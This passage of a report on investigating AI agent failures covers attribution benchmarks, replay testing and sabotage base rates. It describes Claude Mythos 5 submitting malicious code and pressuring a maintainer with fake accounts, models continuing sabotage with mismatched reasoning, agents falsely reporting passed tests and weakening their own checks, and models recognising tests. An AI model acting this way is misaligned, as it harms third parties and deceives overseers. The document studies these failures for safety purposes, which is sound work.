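This definition applies the counterfactual test to a single step. After correcting that step, Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in a run decisive, even if it was harmless, because a run normally succeeds when every later action is correct. To be useful, the definition must let later actions change only as a result of the correction.

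Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If another agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, they consider the run recoverable until that agent fails to catch it.

In an invented example, a user asks a team of agents what it will cost to send 12 people to a conference. The fee is £450 each, so the right answer is £5,400.

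| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Decides to look up the fee and multiply it by 12 |
| 2 | Researcher | Reports last year's fee of £400 |
| 3 | Calculator | Works out 12 × £400 = £4,800 |
| 4 | Checker | Has the job of comparing the fee with the web page, but approves it without looking |
| 5 | Writer | Tells the user £4,800 |

Correcting step 2 gives the right answer, and so does correcting step 4, because the checker would have sent the figure back. Both mistakes are decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition, but they would choose step 2 because it is earlier. Chen and colleagues would choose step 4 because the team could still have recovered until then. A developer who blames step 2 will work on the researcher, and one who blames step 4 will work on the checker. Without a checker, both definitions would lead to step 2.

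Both definitions also treat the outcome as fixed once the steps are fixed, although language models generate text partly at random. Suppose the team had a 90% chance of success before step 2, and the checker catches two-thirds of mistakes like the researcher's. The researcher's mistake then lowers the chance to 60%, and the checker's mistake lowers it to roughly zero, which is the larger drop. The writer might still notice the wrong fee one time in a thousand, so failure is hardly ever strictly inevitable, and somebody has to decide how small a chance of success to treat as zero.

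Some failures have no decisive error in the strict sense. If the writer had also put the wrong currency in the answer, correcting the fee alone would not have made the answer correct. In such cases, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

A decisive error is a step in a run, but the root cause of the failure may lie outside the run. A trace of the PocketOS deletion would include the agent's request to delete the volume but not the lack of an undo window in Railway's API, because that was a property of the host and not a step any agent took.

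### How well models find the step

Experts need a long time to read traces. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. One of these systems, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents, and a program assembled the others for particular questions. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours naming the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The labels are judgements from reading the logs, so nobody knows how often correcting the labelled step and rerunning the system would fix the failure.

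Zhang and colleagues then tried to automate the work, which they call automated failure attribution. They gave language models the logs in three ways:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops as soon as it finds a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

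The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent but only 14.2% for identifying the decisive step. On the logs from Magentic-One, no method found more than 8.77% of the decisive steps, and some did worse than random guessing. The length of the logs contributed to the low step accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that step accuracy in this benchmark averaged around 15% on logs of ten steps and fell almost to zero on logs of nearly 100.

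Binary search of a log lacks the conclusive test that bisection normally has at each midpoint, so a model has to guess from the text which half contains the decisive step. A log of 100 steps takes about seven guesses, and errors compound quickly. A model that reads step by step instead stops at the first apparent mistake, which the system may have corrected later.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the logs were at fault as well as the methods. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but omits what they received, and in at least 21% of its cases they judged that a developer could not reliably locate the error from that alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full traces. The runs come from three systems, one of which is a single programming agent. When the models also knew the correct answer to the task, accuracy was as follows:

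| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Whole log at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| An agent that searches the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same agent, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The best accuracy at finding the decisive step rose from 14.2% in May 2025 to 33.3% in April 2026, but the two benchmarks contain different runs. Most of the improvement seems to come from fuller records of the runs. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and background information from their traces, the searching agent's accuracy at finding the step fell from 30% to 17%, close to the earlier 14.2%. Investigators of deployed systems also often lack the correct answer, and without it the best method found 27.6% of the steps.

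In September 2026, Wang and colleagues used Who&When to test a method that needs no extra training. A language model lists everything in the log that looks slightly wrong, then draws a graph of which steps depended on which. It may link two steps only if the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses the graph to propose a decisive error, then follows the links in both directions and estimates how correcting each neighbouring step would have changed the outcome. Nobody reruns the system with these corrections, so their effects are only predicted. Across six models, the largest gain in step accuracy over the best earlier methods was 8.27%.

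These figures probably understate what is possible now, because the models that Chen and colleagues compared included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Perfect scores are unrealistic, though, since the experts' own first labels agreed only moderately well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. A tool that finds the right step one time in three is useful for deciding where to look first, but it is far too unreliable to be the only basis for assigning blame.

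### Replay as a stronger test

Replaying a run gives an investigator evidence about what would have happened if one factor had been different, whereas reading the trace gives only an opinion. The investigator restores the system to a recorded state, changes that factor, and runs the system forward from there many times. They then do the same without the change and compare how often each version fails.

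A single rerun is weak evidence. Suppose an agent fails in 15 of 25 reruns when nothing changes and in 10 of 25 after a correction. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 14 points, so chance could easily explain it. If the true failure rates are 60% and 40%, the investigator needs about 95 reruns of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In Chen and colleagues' replay method, an agent proposes candidate steps and then reruns the system from those points. Across the 220 runs, it located six more decisive steps than the agent without replay, a modest gain. Replay is more valuable for testing whether the reasons a model gives for an action had anything to do with the action, which reading the transcript cannot settle. Two investigations of Claude models used replay for this purpose in the second half of 2026.

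### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), during one such test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. UK AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

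Some causes were clear from the set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and had switched off the safeguards Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without the internet connection. But it took unsanctioned actions in only nine of its 43 runs, so the connection does not explain why it chose to take them.

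In the trace, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and stated that they were simulated, so it may have attacked because it mistook a real person for a character in the exercise. If so, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run. They cut it just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and compacted it into a summary, as the original software did. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. The model resumed work for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of its tool calls, so nobody outside was at risk. Separately, the team asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope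 of the exercise.

Once the summary contained about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample when the summary contained all 16. When the team added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This seriously weakens the explanation that a mistaken belief caused the attack. Mythos 5 evidently took in the edited summary. It used the edits when it answered questions, and the explicit prohibition stopped 22 of 25 attacks, while 16 facts about the target had stopped none. But it did not treat the fact that the victim was real as a reason to stop.

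Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as the explanation, meaning that the pull towards finishing the task shaped the model's conclusions about the evidence. They list 15 kinds of argument about the maintainer that Mythos 5 and other models used and that the researchers consider clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the errors.

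Another possibility also survives, and it is compatible with motivated reasoning. Mythos 5's training may have taught it to judge such actions correctly when somebody asks, without carrying over to long and difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues could not test this without details of the training. They found a similar gap between answers and conduct in five other models, though it depended partly on the wording of the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all from Anthropic. (Whether any of this amounts to intent is a separate question.)

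### Anthropic's replays of similar incidents

Anthropic used the same technique, which it calls resampling, on three earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In July 2026, the company described these incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement and admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

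Each of the three models responded differently to the changes:

- Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it acknowledge possible harm more often without meaningfully changing its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
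- An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so its restraint may have been luck.

A wrong assumption about permission was therefore a contributing cause for Opus 4.7, and replay can distinguish such a case from that of Mythos 5. The result for the research model shows the risk of relying on a single trace, in which the realisation and the decision to stop looked like cause and effect. Mythos 5 did eventually stand down, so its beliefs mattered somewhat, but much less than its stated reasoning suggested.

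Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single source. Biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that the training tasks directly rewarded it. Adding more exercises aimed at good conduct reduced it, but the company still can't explain where it came from.

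### The limits of replay

Three attacks in only 25 samples is a rate of 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The rate also depends on where in the run sampling starts. Järviniemi and colleagues started just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, when it had already spent a long time preparing to do so. An attack in every sample from that point is therefore consistent with unsanctioned actions in only nine of 43 complete runs.

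A replay also never restores the original situation exactly. Mythos 5 resumed from a summary with invented tool results, and some inserted statements contradicted what was already in the summary. The model detected such contradictions and may have resolved some in favour of the older text. With commercial products, the software may also have changed several times since the failure, and the company may have retired the model. Replay also assumes that nobody has falsified the trace it starts from.

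The hardest problem is that a model may recognise the test, which can distort the results in either direction. A model that realises its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in real ones. In a wider evaluation by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, and they left it out of their replays for a similar reason. Mythos 5 stated this in fewer than 10% of samples, so their main result is probably sound.

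A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead hold back. The wider evaluation used 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, the later Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of samples, and the newer Anthropic models mentioned it far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues think their data cannot settle the question, which seems right. Even a score of zero is ambiguous, because GPT-5.5 also delivered nothing but mainly cited practical obstacles, so an easier target might have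 produced a different result.

The difficulty is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers with access to the model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Investigators could use replay to estimate the effect by varying only the signs that a situation is a test and comparing how often the behaviour occurs.

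## Base rates and the probability of sabotage

When an investigator has ruled out every ordinary cause on the list and still cannot explain a failure, someone may suggest that a person or an AI system caused it on purpose. The probability of sabotage depends on the evidence and on the base rate, which is the proportion of comparable failures that sabotage causes. Nobody knows the base rate for AI systems, and the estimated probability can change greatly with the figure an investigator assumes.

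### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If one failure in 1,000 is sabotage, the odds of sabotage are 1 to 999. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under sabotage than under an ordinary cause. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

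Suppose 1 in 1,000 failures is sabotage, and logs from the hour of the failure are missing in 50% of sabotage cases and 1% of ordinary failures. The likelihood ratio for missing logs is then 50, which raises the odds of sabotage from 1:999 to 50:999. Out of 100,000 failures, 100 are sabotage and 50 of those have missing logs, but so do 999 of the 99,900 ordinary failures. Sabotage therefore accounts for 50 of the 1,049 failures with missing logs, or about 4.8%.

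Now suppose that an alarm also failed to sound, which happens in 40% of sabotage cases and 2% of ordinary failures, a ratio of 20. If the two signs are independent, the odds of sabotage become 1,000 to 999, or a probability of about 50%. Intact logs would instead have roughly halved the original odds, because logs stay intact in 50% of sabotage cases and 99% of ordinary failures.

The probability that a failure with missing logs was sabotage depends partly on how common sabotage is. Concluding that it is 99% because only 1% of ordinary failures lose their logs is an example of what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The fallacy confuses the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) illustrates it with a purse stolen in a city of two million people.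 A witness describes a thief with red hair and brown eyes, which fits 200 residents, or one in 10,000. A man who fits the description is one of those 200, so the probability that he is the thief, based on the description alone, is about 0.5%.

### Signs with a shared origin

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signs are independent under each explanation. Missing logs and a silent alarm may not be, since one full disk can cause both. The correct ratio for the silent alarm compares how often it occurs under each explanation among cases with missing logs. If the alarm is silent in 40% of ordinary failures with missing logs and 80% of sabotage cases with missing logs, the ratio is 2 instead of 20, and the probability of sabotage is 9% instead of 50%.

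A medical expert made this mistake at the English trial of Sally Clark for killing her two babies, putting the chance that both had died naturally at 1 in 73 million. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* points out that the figure was based on the assumption that the deaths were independent. But siblings share genes and a home, so one natural death can make another more likely.

An investigator of AI failures should expect some pieces of evidence to depend on each other. For example, three monitoring systems may all read from one log, and a fault in that log would produce suspicious readings in all three. An investigator who multiplies their likelihood ratios as if they were independent is counting one piece of evidence three times.

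### What elimination leaves

Ruling out ordinary causes is evidence for sabotage, but it is usually weaker than it feels. Suppose that 1% of comparable failures are sabotage, and that an investigator's tests miss 10% of ordinary causes and cannot detect sabotage. The tests will then always find nothing if the cause is sabotage, and will find nothing 10% of the time if the cause is ordinary, so finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 10. This raises the odds of sabotage from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of only about 9%. The remaining 91% is the probability that the tests missed an ordinary cause.

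The result depends on both the prior (the probability before the tests) and the quality of the tests:

| Prior probability of sabotage | After clean tests that miss 10% of ordinary causes | After clean tests that miss 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Few investigators of AI systems could justify claiming a miss rate as low as 1%. The Codex team at OpenAI spent a week ruling out causes and still missed at least one ordinary fault. The miss rate also has to include causes that nobody listed, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

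A clean result also counts against sabotage if the tests could have revealed it. If the tests detect half of all sabotage, the probability of sabotage in the first example rises to only about 5%. Ruling out other causes is therefore rarely enough to make sabotage the best explanation. Investigators also need evidence that is likely under sabotage but not under ordinary faults, such as signs of intent.

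### When a suspicion justifies an inquiry

A 5% probability is far too low for an accusation, since 19 out of 20 such suspicions would be wrong. It can still be high enough to justify an inquiry. An inquiry is worth its cost if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of sabotage, *s* the chance that the inquiry would find and stop it, *L* the loss that stopping it would avoid, and *C* the cost of the inquiry. Suppose an inquiry costs £20,000 and has a 50% chance of success, and that a saboteur who went on undetected would do another £2 million of damage. At a probability of 5%, the inquiry is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × £2 million = £50,000, so the company should go ahead. The break-even probability is £20,000 / (0.5 × £2 million), or 2%.

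With these figures, the 1% prior in the elimination example would not justify an inquiry, but the 9% probability after clean tests would. Waiting for those tests reduces the inquiry's value only if evidence disappears in the meantime. If the logs expire and the inquiry's chance of success falls to 10%, an inquiry at a 5% probability of sabotage is worth only £10,000, half its cost.

*L* includes only losses that the inquiry can still prevent. If a company has lost £2 million, with no prospect of recovering the money or of a repeat, it has much less reason to investigate than the size of the loss suggests. *C* should include the harm to innocent people who learn that they are under suspicion, which is a reason to begin with steps that do not single anyone out.

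### Where a base rate comes from

The 1% and 0.1% above are invented. To get a real figure, an investigator has to choose a group of similar past failures, but every failure belongs to many such groups, with different rates of sabotage. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

Telecommunications companies in the European Union must report significant incidents to national authorities, so the industry has better incident records than most. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) lists 188 incidents for that year. System failures caused 113 of them (60%), human errors 35 (19%), natural phenomena 25 (13%) and malicious actions 15 (8%). Operators attributed 65 of the incidents to third-party failures, and only two of those (3%) were malicious. If an outside supplier's AI system brings down a phone network, an investigator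 could defend either 8% or 3% as the prior probability of malicious action.

A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. Two malicious incidents out of 65 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 10%. Neither figure applies well to AI. Nearly half of the malicious telecom incidents involved cut cables, and arson caused more lost hours of service for users than any other single cause. National reporting thresholds have also changed over the years, and they exclude small incidents, which may have a different mix of causes.

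*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) is a recent attempt at a reference class for AI systems. It analyses 150 incidents in systems with several interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, such as LangChain and AutoGen, and 53 were anonymized company reports collected between January 2024 and December 2025. To be included, an incident needed a documented root cause and had to either affect users or require an on-call engineer to respond. The paper excludes failures with external causes, such as a cloud provider outage, unless the system's design made the effects worse.

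The two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories:

| Category | Share of incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25.3% | Outdated search index |
| Generation | 20.7% | Invented content after poor search results |
| Tools | 19.3% | Spreading timeouts |
| Orchestration | 18.7% | Endless retries |
| Integration | 16.0% | Data changing type between components |

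The 23 modes are classified by mechanism, not intent, so none of them is sabotage. Three sound like attacks: planted instructions in retrieved text, manipulation of the context to get past safety rules, and tools that give an agent more permissions than it should have. Each accounts for 4.0% of the incidents, and together they account for 12%. The share with deliberate causes could be lower or higher, because an agent can gain excessive permissions through a careless setting, and somebody could leave a search index out of date on purpose.

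The way Paul and Nandy chose their incidents makes it even harder to estimate a rate of sabotage. They required a documented root cause, which excludes unexplained failures, and those are likely to include successful sabotage. Open-source projects may discuss a suspected attack privately, and a company can decline to share an embarrassing report. The company incidents also came from only a few organisations. None of this matters much for the study's purpose, which was to find common technical faults and ways to contain them.

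The sample would be too small even if it were random and the researchers had recorded intent perfectly. Finding no sabotage in 150 incidents would rule out only rates above about 2%, as with 150 repetitions of a test. It would therefore not distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, and the elimination example gave very different answers for those two priors.

### Measured behaviour of AI agents

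Researchers can also test how often AI models commit sabotage when given the chance. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues placed four Claude models as research agents at an AI company. Some of the research threatened the model's own continued operation. A language model graded the transcripts, with human reviewers as a check. They found no unprompted sabotage across 297 scenarios, and UK AISI attributes the few positive results to grader errors. An earlier round of tests on three other Claude models and GPT-5, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), also found no clear sabotage. Every flagged transcript that the reviewers read was a false alarm, as Bayes' rule predicts when the behaviour is very rare and the grader makes occasional mistakes.

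Kirk and colleagues also started models partway through a task in which earlier steps had begun to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The 7% figure applies only if sabotage has already begun, so it is not a suitable prior for an ordinary failure, but it is relevant when one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

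The result of zero is reassuring but doesn't establish the base rate. When asked, all four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use, so they may behave differently at work. The tests also measure sabotage per task, while an investigator needs the rate per failure. If an agent sabotages one task in 100,000 and fails for ordinary reasons in one task in 100, about one failure in 1,000 is sabotage. But one run without sabotage in each of 297 scenarios can only exclude rates above about 1% per task, even if the scenarios are typical of real work. At a 1% sabotage rate, with the same rate of ordinary failures, half of the agent's failures would be sabotage. The tests would need to be about a thousand times larger to support a prior of 1 in 1,000 by themselves.

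Records of real work avoid the problem of models recognising a test. *SWE-chat* is a growing collection of sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents on public repositories. An August 2026 analysis covered 8,600 sessions from this collection and from the analysts' own work. A language model looked for misleading reports of success, such as a claim that tests had passed when the agent had never run them, and a second model challenged the severe findings. About 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case, in which the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened a check on its own work without permission, often because it prioritised finishing the task. Nearly half of these cases came from one user, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules, so the rate for other users may be quite different.

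These rates are more useful for estimating a likelihood ratio than as rates of sabotage, since an agent that exaggerates its success is usually not trying to damage anything. If 1.8% of ordinary sessions contain a false report of success, then finding one before a failure gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.018, or about 56, even if every sabotaging agent makes such a report. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the probability of sabotage would be at most 5.3%. The real ratio is probably lower, because false reports of success should be more common in sessions that end in failure than in sessions overall.

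### Detection bias

Even a complete archive of past investigations would give a misleading base rate, because it contains what investigators concluded and not what happened. Suppose that 1% of failures are sabotage, that investigators recognise 20% of those cases, and that they misjudge 0.1% of all other failures as sabotage. For 100,000 failures, the archive looks like this:

| True cause | Recorded as sabotage | Recorded as something else | Total |
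|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Other causes | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
| Total | 299 | 99,701 | 100,000 |

The archive's recorded rate of sabotage is 0.3%, but the true rate is 1%. A third of the recorded cases are false, and 80% of real cases are missing from the archive. This error carries over into later investigations. An investigator who uses 0.3% as a prior and finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 will put the probability of sabotage at 13%. With the true prior, it would be 34%.

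If investigators knew their error rates, they could correct the sabotage rate recorded in the archive. Let *r* be the recorded rate, *d* the share of real sabotage that they recognise, and *f* the share of other failures that they mistake for sabotage. The true rate is then (*r* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*), which gives 1% here. But the result depends heavily on *d* and *f*. If investigators recognised half of all sabotage instead of a fifth, the same recorded rate would imply a true rate of 0.4%. If they mistook 0.3% of other failures for sabotage instead of 0.1%, the recorded rate would be consistent with no sabotage. Nobody has measured these error rates for AI failures, and they probably vary between companies, since some have reasons not to look for sabotage.

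The errors can also cluster around one suspect. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes an imaginary ward where annual deaths rise from 100 to 200, perhaps because the patients are sicker. An innocent nurse joined just before the increase. Unbiased reviewers would call 10% of the deaths suspicious, which gives 10 before the nurse arrived and 20 after. If reviewers who know about the nurse instead call 5% of the earlier deaths and 15% of the later ones suspicious, they will find 5 before and 30 after, a sixfold increase instead of a doubling.

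The same thing could happen to an engineer or AI model under suspicion if colleagues look harder at failures involving the suspect. Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some of the people who assess the evidence. A company investigating AI failures could remove the names of engineers and models from the reports before anyone decides which failures look deliberate.

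### The case of Lucia de Berk

In 2003, a Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life imprisonment for murdering patients. On appeal in 2004, judges convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders. The case rested partly on a calculation by the law psychologist Henk Elffers, who estimated a 1 in 342 million chance that an innocent nurse would be present at so many deaths and resuscitations. A court acquitted her at a retrial in 2010.

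Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, give the data behind the calculation:

| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents in de Berk's shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |
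| Total | 1,734 | 201 | 27 | 14 |

Elffers calculated a p-value for each of three wards and multiplied them together. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) shows why the product is not a valid p-value. A nurse with an average record would have a p-value of about a half in each ward. After 100 wards, the product would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which would wrongly make the nurse look guilty of murder.

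Ronald Fisher's standard method corrects for this. For three probabilities with the product *P*, it gives *P*(1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2), where *λ* = −ln *P*. For Elffers' product of 1 in 342 million, the result is about 1 in 1.6 million. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado state in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (2021) that Fisher's method would have given 1 in 1,000, but that does not follow from Elffers' product. Pooling the three wards gives 1 in 3.8 million, according to Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, which is much closer to the formula's result. The corrected figure would therefore still have been small enough to impress a court.

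Elffers treated all nurses and all shifts as equally likely to have an incident. But some nurses work more of the difficult shifts, and some call a doctor sooner, which turns an event into a recorded incident. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let the rate vary between nurses according to an exponential distribution. An average nurse would have *m* = 201 × 27/1,734 ≈ 3.13 incidents in de Berk's 201 shifts, and under their model the probability of at least 14 is (*m*/(1 + *m*))¹⁴, or about 1 in 49. They call this variation modest, but it means that two randomly chosen nurses differ in their rates by a factor of two or more in two-thirds of cases. The true probability may be well below 1 in 49, but the comparison shows that Elffers' answer depended on an assumption nobody had tested.

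The data were also biased. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, and some medical experts classified an incident as suspicious because she had been present. According to Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, one incident first attributed to her had happened during her holiday, and was then reclassified as no incident. Omitting a few incidents can change the result greatly. For the children's hospital alone, the calculation gives a probability of 1 in 9 million, but it would give 1 in 1,889 if witnesses had forgotten eight incidents among the 887 shifts that de Berk did not work.

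The calculation also depended on the choice of reference class. Elffers multiplied his figure for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have had such a record. Meester and colleagues object that he could equally have used the number of nurses in the hospital or in the Netherlands, which would have made the coincidence much less surprising. They prefer to discard the data that first raised the suspicion and test the suspicion only on data from the other hospital. That gives a probability of 0.022, or about 1 in 45, when the two wards there are treated separately.

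Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that de Berk was innocent. Murder by a nurse is extremely rare. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any particular medical worker is a murderer at around one in millions, so a cluster of deaths that is a million times more probable under murder than under chance could still be a coincidence.

The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to calculate the probability of de Berk's guilt with Bayes' rule, as Meester and colleagues describe. He started with a prior of 1 in 100,000 and used four likelihood ratios: 1/2 because de Berk never confessed, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 7,000 for the incidents during her shifts, and 5 for a diary entry about a compulsion. Treating them as independent, he arrived at odds of 8.75 to 1, or a probability of about 90%, which he considered too low for a conviction.

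The toxicological evidence was later discredited, which Gill, Fenton and Lagnado consider the key to de Berk's exoneration. Giving that evidence a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 50 lowers de Vos's estimate of the probability of guilt from 90% to 15%. If the ratio for the incidents is also reduced from 7,000 to 100, to allow for biased records and differences between nurses, the probability falls to about 1 in 400.

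## What makes a cause deliberate

Before estimating the probability of sabotage, an investigator needs to know what counts as sabotage. This was simple at de Berk's trial, because anyone who poisons a patient on purpose means to harm the patient. But people who change an AI system on purpose often don't intend the harm it then causes.

A deliberate cause is an act or omission by which a person, organisation or AI system meant to cause the failure or conceal it. Sabotage is a deliberate cause in which the actor wants to damage work or a system and wants the damage to look like something else.

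### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The *Model Penal Code*, an influential template for American criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind. The examples here are invented.

| State of mind | Attitude to the harmful result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious object | An engineer corrupts a training run so that a rival's project fails |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain it will follow | An engineer takes over a shared server, knowing that a colleague's run will crash |
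| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | An engineer skips a test, aware that the change could delete customers' data |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | An engineer never considers whether the change affects customers' data |

Only purpose makes a cause deliberate in the sense used here. The difficult boundary is with knowledge, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for it. Suppose an agent chose action *a*, and let *U* be the value the agent expects. The agent intended outcome *o* if some alternative *a′* would have been just as good for it, had *o* been certain to happen anyway:

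*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a′*, with *o* certain)

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 20, the fire gains him 80 and doing nothing gains him 0. If the payout were certain anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would have no reason to set the fire, so he intended to get the payout. If the car's destruction were certain anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still set the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would. When an agent has several reasons to act and none is sufficient alone, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that would remove the need to act if all of them were certain anyway.

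A cause is deliberate in the narrow sense, which lawyers call direct intent, if the agent behind it wanted the failure. Indirect intent is broader and also includes side effects the agent was almost certain would occur. The narrow sense is more useful to an investigator because it helps predict what happens after a fix. Someone who wanted the failure will look for another way to cause it, while someone who only accepted it will usually stop when they can get what they want without it.

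The test also separates a deliberate act from a deliberate failure. Anthropic wrote the April 2026 brevity instruction on purpose to shorten answers, but it did not intend to make them worse. Omissions are harder to classify. The *Model Penal Code* punishes an omission only where the law specifically provides for it or imposes a duty to act. Similarly, an engineer's failure to report a known fault is a deliberate cause if the engineer stayed silent so that a launch would fail, but not if the engineer forgot. Sometimes the fault is accidental and only the cover-up is deliberate, so evidence of a cover-up does not prove that the fault was deliberate.

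Four kinds of actor can deliberately cause a failure. An outsider has no legitimate access to the system. An insider has access and uses it against the organisation's wishes. The developer or operator can cause a failure as an organisation, through decisions it has authorised. The AI system can also cause one without anybody asking it to.

### An outsider: Amazon Q

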